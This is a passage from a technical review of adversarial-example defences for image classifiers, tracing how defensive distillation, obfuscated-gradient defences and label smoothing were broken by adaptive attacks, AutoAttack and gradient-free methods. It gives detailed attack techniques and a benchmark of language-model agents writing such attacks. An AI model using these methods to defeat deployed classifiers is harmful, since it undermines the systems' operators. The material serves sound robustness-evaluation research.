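The same paper shows that the original robustness score was misleading, because it mostly reflected the failures of one attack. On MNIST, the average change that the saliency-map attack needed to reach the easiest wrong class was 108 pixels after distillation at $T = 20$. With Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, the same average was 10 pixels for the network distilled at $T = 100$ and 8.5 for the ordinary one. This is an improvement of about 18%, compared with 790% under the original score. On CIFAR-10, the L0 attack needed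 an average of 7.4 pixels with distillation and 5.9 without, an increase of 25%, whereas the original score had risen by 556%.

### Why the older attacks failed

Vanishing gradients account for most of these failures. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack uses the optimiser L-BFGS to minimise the size of the change plus the cross-entropy loss. On a distilled network, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the optimiser stops where it started. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to where the nearest boundary would then be, fails for the same reason. So does the saliency-map attack when it takes its derivatives from the softmax. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again when it minimised the logit difference, and noted that dividing the logits by $T$ would also fix the attack.

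The original version of the saliency-map attack used derivatives of the logits, and these do not vanish, but it also failed. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to how the attack weighs the classes. Suppose that changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class would still have a probability near zero. They argued that larger logits magnify this flaw.

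However, scale alone cannot be the reason, because multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100 for every pair of pixels, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pairs unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the logits in some other way, perhaps by making those of the unlikely classes vary more, and the explanation does not cover this.

FGSM fails against distillation at first because the gradient is zero, but Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still resisted it after the division by $T$, and that they could not explain why. For this result they cited Papernot and McDaniel, whose short report on FGSM does not describe that division. FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one step. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on an ordinary MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen wrong class for only 42% of images, even when they searched for the best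 step size. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how close the adversarial examples are to the original images.

### Adversarial examples built on other networks

An attacker can also ignore the distilled network's gradients and build adversarial examples on a different network. Carlini and Wagner did this by raising $\kappa$, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed all others in their L2 attack. With $\kappa = 0$, an adversarial example lies just across the decision boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the example further past the boundary, so it is more likely to fool the second network too.

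They first trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, nearly all examples still transferred, but only at $\kappa = 40$. A more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

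This attacker needed the original training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that requirement. Several of them had also invented defensive distillation. Their attacker can submit images to a network and see only the predicted label, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of starting images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target network to label them.
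2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. For each image, compute the direction in which the substitute's output for the assigned label changes fastest, and take a small step that way to make a new image.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and train again.

After a few rounds, the substitute's decision boundaries resemble the target's, although the attacker has not seen the target's weights or probabilities. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

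Papernot and colleagues tried this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM did poorly when applied directly to these networks, but perturbations computed on the substitute succeeded at every temperature. The attacker with less access did better because the substitute, trained only on hard labels at the ordinary temperature, still had usable gradients. Since single-step perturbations can fool a distilled network, the direct attack fails because it does not find a good direction, even though one exists.

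Papernot and colleagues described distillation as a case of gradient masking, a term they introduced in that paper. For comparison, they ran the substitute attack against adversarially trained networks. Only 1.31% of the transferred examples succeeded when epsilon was 0.3 in both training and the attack, but 38.54% succeeded when epsilon was 0.15 in training and 0.3 in the attack.

### The extended version

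The defenders' report on FGSM came out in the same month as the first break and does not address the modified saliency-map attack. Papernot and McDaniel responded more fully in 2017 by redesigning the defence. The revised version still uses one trained network to relabel the data for another, but drops the high temperature and the soft labels that record which classes look alike.

The new labels record uncertainty instead. The first network trains on hard labels at temperature 1. It then processes each training image 20 times with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of units on every pass. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is unsure about the image. Call this variance $\sigma(x)$, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be its largest value over the training set. The second network has an additional outlier class, and its label for image $x$ is

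$$\text{outlier class: } \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad \text{correct class: } 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

with zero for every other class. Here $\alpha$ is a weight, set to 0.9, and has nothing to do with the saliency-map attack. The hope is that the second network will learn to be uncertain far from the training data and send adversarial examples to the outlier class. An extra term in the loss, based on the logits, is there to handle small perturbations.

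Papernot and McDaniel tested the method only on MNIST. The defended network classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network with the same architecture and training time, and sent fewer than 1% to the outlier class. They attacked the defence with an FGSM-type method, the saliency-map attack, and an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. These fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The defended network correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks, as long as the perturbation's L2 length stayed below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5.

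Papernot and McDaniel also checked for hidden gradients, the weakness that had undone the original defence. Adversarial examples built on separate networks, some defended and some not, fooled the new network about as often as direct attacks did. This is better evidence than the original defence ever had, because hidden gradients would have made the transferred examples more successful than the direct attacks. But an attack that works within a known range of settings already partly breaks the defence, and later attackers could improve on it. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and results on MNIST often fail to carry over to colour photographs.

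### Distilling a robust teacher

Some later methods, called adversarial distillation, do produce robust networks because the teacher has already been through adversarial training. This moves the teacher's decision boundary farther from the data, and the student can learn robustness from it. The teacher in defensive distillation has a boundary close to the data, so it has no robustness to pass on.

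*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits Goldblum and colleagues with the first method of this kind, adversarially robust distillation. The student, usually a smaller network, trains on adversarially perturbed images and learns to give probabilities close to those the teacher gives for the clean versions. Defensive distillation, by contrast, does not train the student on adversarial examples. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to later research, the robustness comes from adversarial training and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it.

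The transfer can fail even with a strong teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) took teachers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, and used six methods to train 18-layer students from each. It measured the students' accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Students of some teachers averaged more than three percentage points below the 46.46% reached by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that needs no teacher.

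### Recent tests of the original defence

Researchers still test defensive distillation in applied work, often against attacks weaker than the ones that broke it. The most informative recent test is in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar et al., 2025), which studies classifiers that help run mobile phone networks. One detects radio jamming, and another decides when to switch off cells to save power. The attacker observes a classifier's inputs and predictions, trains a clone on them, and uses the clone to compute a single perturbation that works on many inputs. This method closely resembles the substitute attack from 2016.

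On the jamming detector, the attacker needed an average perturbation only 0.05 larger to overcome distillation than to fool the undefended classifier. Adversarial training raised the required average perturbation by 0.16. On the power-saving classifier, distillation did better than adversarial training against small perturbations and gave uneven results against large ones. Gajjar and colleagues generated the examples for adversarial training with the same clone that the attacker used, which gave adversarial training an advantage. The small benefit from distillation is what one would expect from the earlier experiments, because a clone has its own gradients.

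Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that distillation cut the success of attacks on a skin-lesion classifier by 38%, with less effect against iterative attacks such as PGD. Adversarial training cut it by 58%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the temperature nor the perturbation size, and the only attack described in its experimental set-up is Nightshade, which corrupts training data instead of altering inputs to a finished classifier. The paper also reports that distillation made the classifier 15% slower to run, although the standard procedure adds no computation when the classifier runs.

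Surveys treat the defence differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work and concludes that distillation is insufficient unless combined with other measures, such as adversarial training. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) repeat the original claim that distillation lowers attack success from 95% to less than 0.5%, and do not mention in their entry on the method that it has been broken.

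## Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation was the first clear case of a problem that later caused many other defences to fail. Papernot and colleagues named the problem gradient masking and described it as building a model that has no useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output stays constant until a different training image becomes the closest one, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, even near the decision boundary. The attacker can still build adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the classifier and use them on the original.

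A network masks its gradients at an image, for a given norm and epsilon, when some change no larger than epsilon makes the network misclassify the image, but an attacker who follows the gradient does not find such a change. For a robust network, no such change exists. A weak attack can also fail on a network with good gradients, for instance because it takes too few steps. In all three cases, the experimenter sees high accuracy under attack. More steps, better step sizes and more starting points will often expose a weak attack. Telling masking from robustness requires either an attack that succeeds or a proof that none can.

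Gradients can also be partly useful to an attacker, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. It calls for a metric that would reveal masking the way validation accuracy reveals overfitting. Without such a metric, a researcher who suspects masking has to design a new attack for each network.

Smooth networks are especially prone to gradient masking because a gradient describes only infinitesimally small changes. Papernot and colleagues argued that a defence which smooths the network in a small neighbourhood of the training images is a form of masking. It shrinks the gradients there, but an attacker can take a direction from another network and move far enough along it to leave the neighbourhood. They concluded that defenders should prepare for finite changes rather than infinitesimal ones.

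### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns from masking caused by the defence's design. It calls the second kind obfuscated gradients and identifies three types, each with its own method for overcoming it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the problematic step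 with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. BPDA also defeats Goodfellow's staircase, because a straight line closely approximates a staircase with 255 small steps.

Defences that randomise the network or its input produce stochastic gradients. The gradient for one random draw can differ a lot from the gradient of the average output, so attackers average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

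Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a clean-up procedure that repeatedly adjusts an image before the network classifies it. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search only among images that the procedure does not change.

To see how common these effects were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Four of the seven show the size of the drop:

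| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations (ImageNet) | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a clean-up procedure (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. The two defences without obfuscated gradients, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, kept all of their claimed accuracy.

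Some of the broken defences made networks less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone. A network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under attack in its original tests. The new attack cut this to 30%, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had trained against an attack that rarely found the images that could fool it, so it never learned to resist them.

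Smoothness training normally adds no randomness or non-differentiable steps, so its gradient masking is mostly learned. This masking tends to take two forms. In saturation, large logits flatten the softmax until the gradient rounds to zero, as in defensive distillation. This looks like a vanishing gradient, although Athalye and colleagues reserve that term for long computations and would class the rounding as a numerical fault. In the other form, the gradient has an ordinary size, but the loss surface curves so sharply that the gradient predicts changes in the loss accurately only very close to the image.

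### How one-step training can mask gradients

FGSM works if the loss is nearly linear within epsilon of the image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that a flexible network can therefore reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two quite different ways. It can become robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss. Or it can bend its loss surface until the linear approximation fails, and then FGSM produces harmless images. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes this degenerate solution as

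$$\mathrm{loss}(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \ \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta).$$

A single pixel can illustrate gradient masking. Suppose epsilon is 0.3 and the loss at the pixel's original value is 0.05. To the left, the loss rises gently to 0.1 at −0.3. To the right, it dips slightly, then climbs to 4 at +0.2. The gradient at the original value points left, so FGSM moves the pixel by −0.3 and finds a loss of 0.1. Because this loss is so low, training on that example barely changes the model, and the peak on the right remains. A PGD attack that starts beyond the dip will climb it easily.

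*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that FGSM had become a weaker attack when used against such networks, producing images that even networks with no defence classified easily. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises the particular perturbations it trained on.

Papernot and colleagues' tests of MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples fit this account. They ran FGSM directly on each network, in addition to the substitute attack described earlier.

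| Epsilon in training | Epsilon in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Against the network trained with the smaller epsilon, the attacker did much better without the network's own gradients. Against the one trained with the larger epsilon, the two attacks were about equal at 0.3, and the direct attack was stronger at 0.4, as it should be. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of real robustness to larger changes. However, both columns use a one-step attack, so they don't show how the second network would do against PGD.

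Training on PGD examples avoids the degenerate solution in most cases but takes several times as much computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposes a remedy that needs less computation, in which some of the FGSM examples come from other, already trained networks. Changes in the loss surface of the network being trained cannot weaken those examples. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds penalty terms to the loss and reports that the resulting networks also withstand multi-step attacks.

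### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking. None of them would occur if the attack were working properly.

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack has many chances to improve on a single step, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. In the original tests of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples from another network cut accuracy to 67%, but the white-box attack left 80%.
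- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not reach 100% success. If every pixel value can move by 0.5, an attacker can turn all images into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell them apart.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within epsilon of the image.
- A larger epsilon does not raise the success rate, even though it gives the attacker more images to choose from.

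A warning sign shows that something is wrong with the test, but the cause still needs checking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tried random perturbations on a complicated defence for MNIST and saw its accuracy fall below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The defence was itself random and got 5 to 10% of unaltered digits wrong on any given run, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same image until the classifier misclassified it.

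The absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but many later papers used it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defence uses adversarial training, adds random noise to the weights or layer outputs, and learns the noise's strength. Popovic and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. They repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws. The table gives accuracy under attack for the version with one noise level per layer of weights.

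| Epsilon | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

With ordinary PGD, the noise seems to help by 5 to 10 points, but with averaged gradients, the noisy networks do worse than the plain ones. The same reversal occurred for every version of the noise they tested with PGD, including on a transformer. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but acknowledge that even this might miss some cases.

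### Designing an adaptive attack

Since no checklist is sufficient, the main evidence for an unproven defence is its performance against an attacker who understands it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker may use all knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the stated threat model, such as the norm and epsilon. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker starts again. They also consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computation artificially, since making each adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

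By 2020 almost all researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. Most ended up no more accurate under attack than an undefended classifier. The successful attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without checking whether it suited the new one.

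They start by finding out why the existing attack fails. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors intended this to make gradients useless. They had tested it with 20 to 40 steps of PGD, so the attack might have been too short. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps on CIFAR-10, but the loss still jumped up and down, and adversarial examples appeared seemingly by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. Each gradient was therefore correct only within its own flat stretch.

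Based on this diagnosis, the new attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. It took 100 such steps, or about two million gradients per image. The inventors had claimed 13.1% accuracy for the plain network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

Often the attacker needs a different loss. A good loss is easy to optimise, and a higher value always means that the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that flagged an image as adversarial if small random noise changed its logits in an unusual way. It caught PGD examples because the classifier was too confident in them, and Carlini–Wagner examples because they lay so close to the decision boundary that noise pushed them back over it. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary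 image from another class and looked for a perturbation that would reproduce its logits. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When they also averaged the new objective over random noise, the detector caught none. The defence's inventors had tried averaging too, but it was not enough because they kept the old objective.

If a component destroys the gradient, the attacker can remove or replace it while searching for adversarial examples, then test the resulting images on the intact defence. For example, an attacker can divide a distilled network's logits by the temperature. Another defence computed $\log(\exp(y))$ at its output, which mathematically equals $y$ but gave unstable gradients when computed numerically. The defence failed once the attackers removed this step.

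When no usable gradient can be recovered, the attacker can transfer adversarial examples from another network or use a gradient-free search. Transfer takes little computation but can fail even when the target is not robust, because two networks with the same architecture may still differ a lot internally. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Gradient-free attacks query the target itself. Some estimate the gradient by comparing the target's scores on nearby images, and others use only the predicted label. With enough queries, they can do as well as gradient-based attacks, or better if the gradients are masked.

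No single one of these strategies would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be carefully tuned to each defence.

### AutoAttack

A standard test can still catch many common mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of twice epsilon and halve it whenever too few recent steps have improved the loss, returning each time to the best image so far. FAB searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

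One of the PGD versions maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be immune to the scale of the logits. For an image with correct class $y$, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin when the prediction is correct. For the logits (4, 1, 0) used earlier, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/4. For (400, 100, 0) it is −300/400, which is the same, so enlarging the logits no longer hides anything. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

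The effect is large on networks with saturated outputs. One published CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 81.30% of clean images, 79.67% after PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% after PGD with the DLR loss. Almost all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero, and Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective. Another network's accuracy was 89.48% after the cross-entropy attack and 0% after the DLR attack.

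AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original tests on 48 of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and came within 0.03 points of the original result on the other. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. AutoAttack needed no tuning, which makes results from different papers comparable, so Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimal test for any new defence.

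A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a defence it was not designed for. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-WTA network with 18.5% accuracy, whereas the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-WTA left 0.16%, although the two networks may not have been identical. AutoAttack's individual results did include a warning sign, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44% accuracy, while FAB found no adversarial examples. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when its gradient-free attack lowered accuracy the most.

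*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews later work and reports that an attack called Margin Decomposition beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also reports that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. Both findings are second-hand, but the masking is plausible because any training method that relies on an attack can end up weakening that attack.

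### Measuring robustness from sampled gradients

The CLEVER score does not depend on attacks, but Goodfellow's staircase example showed that gradient masking can still make it overestimate a network's robustness. Goodfellow also objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the network, whereas a security guarantee requires an actual bound.

Attacks and CLEVER also err in the same direction. An attack that misses the nearest adversarial example overstates the distance to it, and so does CLEVER when its samples miss the steepest point. If CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant at a tenth of its true value, the radius comes out ten times too large. Flat gradients cause both errors at once, so a researcher might mistake the agreement between a failed attack and a high CLEVER score for independent confirmation of robustness.

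### Attacks designed by AI agents

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do what Tramèr and colleagues thought could not be automated. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course on breaking defences. An AI agent receives the code of a defence, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. The attack counts as successful if accuracy falls below half its original value, which is a lower bar than a complete break.

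The agent first gets the defence to run in a standard form, then makes it differentiable, then tries FGSM to check that the gradient is useful for an attack, and finally runs an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in the March 2025 version of the benchmark, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

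Gradient masking also stopped the agents. In one case the model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When gradients could be computed but didn't help the attack, the model never found the right fix. It tried substitutions similar to BPDA, but without the diagnosis that Tramèr and colleagues put first.

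Scores rose quickly. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July, report these success rates:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Attacks that broke some of the defences had already been published, and the models may have seen them in training. But in the March experiments, giving an agent the paper that described the attack did not significantly improve its results. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

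Agents can also tune existing attacks. In *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026), language models adjust and combine three attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner and saliency-map attacks, for each image. Lee and colleagues report that the resulting attacks transfer better between architectures. Better transfer helps an attacker who cannot see the target network, but breaking an unfamiliar defence also requires working out why the usual attacks fail on it.

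## Label smoothing, logit penalties and saturating networks

Defensive distillation flattened a network's output indirectly, by changing the temperature. Other methods aim for flat outputs directly by softening the labels, penalising large logits, or driving the hidden units into the flat parts of their activation functions. Most add almost no computation to ordinary training, and several appeared to match or beat adversarial training in their first tests.

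### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the new label is

$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow tried label smoothing in 2016 as a replacement for defensive distillation that needs less computation, and found that it partly resisted FGSM. It did little against the saliency-map attack, which still succeeded 86% of the time in Papernot and colleagues' test on MNIST. They suggested that smoothing might stop simple attacks but not iterative ones.

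Much heavier smoothing stops ordinary iterative attacks too. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a large CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.9$, which gives the correct class a label of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The network classified 94.74% of clean images correctly. The table compares its accuracy under several attacks, with epsilon at 8/255, to that of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial method.

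| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD with 18 restarts and varying target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD examples from an undefended network | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with 20 restarts from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

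Two of these results are warning signs of gradient masking. One-step FGSM did more damage than 20-step PGD, and examples built on an undefended network did far more damage than PGD on the smoothed network itself. The strongest attack, Output Diversified Initialization, uses starting points that give very different logits instead of sampling them at random. The starting point also affected the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which left 37.83% accuracy when started from the original image and 8.49% from a black one.

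Fu and colleagues showed how smoothing changes the logits. Let $M_i$ be the correct class's logit minus the logit of class $i$. The loss becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \ne y} M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which always falls as the margin grows. The first term rises with the margin, so the total has a minimum. If all the $M_i$ are equal, the minimum is at $\log(K/\alpha - K + 1)$. For ten classes, this is about 4.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The measured logits fit this well, ranging from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

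Label smoothing therefore does the opposite of defensive distillation, which makes the logits so large that the softmax saturates. Smaller logits can mean smaller gradients, but this alone would not hinder FGSM or PGD, because both use only the sign of each gradient entry. The attacks must therefore be going in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues concluded that the attacks get stuck at local optima, but could not explain why smoothing creates these.

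*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) offers a possible reason. An attack on the margin tries to raise a rival class's logit and lower the correct class's, so its gradient is the sum of two parts. If the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, possibly to an image that the network still classifies correctly. The paper introduces the Margin Decomposition attack to exploit this imbalance. Fu and colleagues report that the paper names label smoothing as a cause, but they doubt that the imbalance explains everything.

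They still recommend label smoothing for someone who needs a low level of protection quickly. That is hard to accept, because an attacker without access to the smoothed network's weights can cut its accuracy to 8% using adversarial examples made on an ordinary network.

### Margins and slopes shrink together

When the margin shrinks, robustness improves only if the slope shrinks by a larger factor. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing helps because it brings the gradients of different logits closer together. But its estimate of the perturbation an attacker needs has a fixed 1 in the numerator where it should have the difference between the two classes' scores, which smoothing also shrinks.

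Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, kept both quantities. If the logits were linear, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that lets class $j$ overtake the correct class $y$ would be

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{Z_y - Z_j}{\|\nabla_x Z_y - \nabla_x Z_j\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients. They found that adversarial training shrinks both the numerator and the denominator, but shrinks the denominator much more. Label smoothing alone also shrinks both, and the collapse of the numerator fully cancels the benefit, so robustness fell slightly.

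But adding Gaussian noise to the training images sharply reduced the denominator. The networks were trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing, a penalty on large logits, and without adversarial examples. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reports that on CIFAR-10, with epsilon at 8/255, these networks reached about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. It also reports that training them took one-eighth of the computation of 7-step PGD training.

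The 50% is open to doubt because the formula uses gradients at the image itself, so a small flat patch around the image raises $\epsilon_L$ even if the boundary has not moved. Shafahi and colleagues also found that networks trained with more noise did better against attacks that leave "the flattened region" by starting with a random perturbation. If the networks had been robust throughout the permitted distance, a random start should have made little difference.

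### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

Logit squeezing came from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, along with two related penalties. In each case the network minimises its usual loss plus one of these terms, where $\lambda$ sets the strength:

- **Logit squeezing:** $\lambda\,\|Z(x)\|$, which penalises large logits.
- **Clean logit pairing:** $\lambda$ times the average L2 loss between $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$, where $x$ and $x'$ are two randomly chosen training images.
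- **Adversarial logit pairing:** the same penalty, but with $x'$ an adversarial example made from $x$.

Clean logit pairing looks odd because two random images usually belong to different classes and should have different logits. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control and were surprised that it worked. They guessed that it helped by making the logits smaller, so they tried logit squeezing. A network can shrink its logits without moving its decision boundary, so there is no direct reason to expect either penalty to improve robustness. Adversarial pairing has a better rationale, since it discourages the logits from changing when an attacker changes the image.

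On MNIST, with epsilon at 0.3, logit squeezing with Gaussian noise kept 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone. On ImageNet, the best earlier defence had kept 1.5% accuracy under strong white-box attacks. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks of up to ten steps with epsilon at 16/255, and reported that adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training. In a separate test on a 101-layer network, logit pairing kept 30.2% and label smoothing 1.6%.

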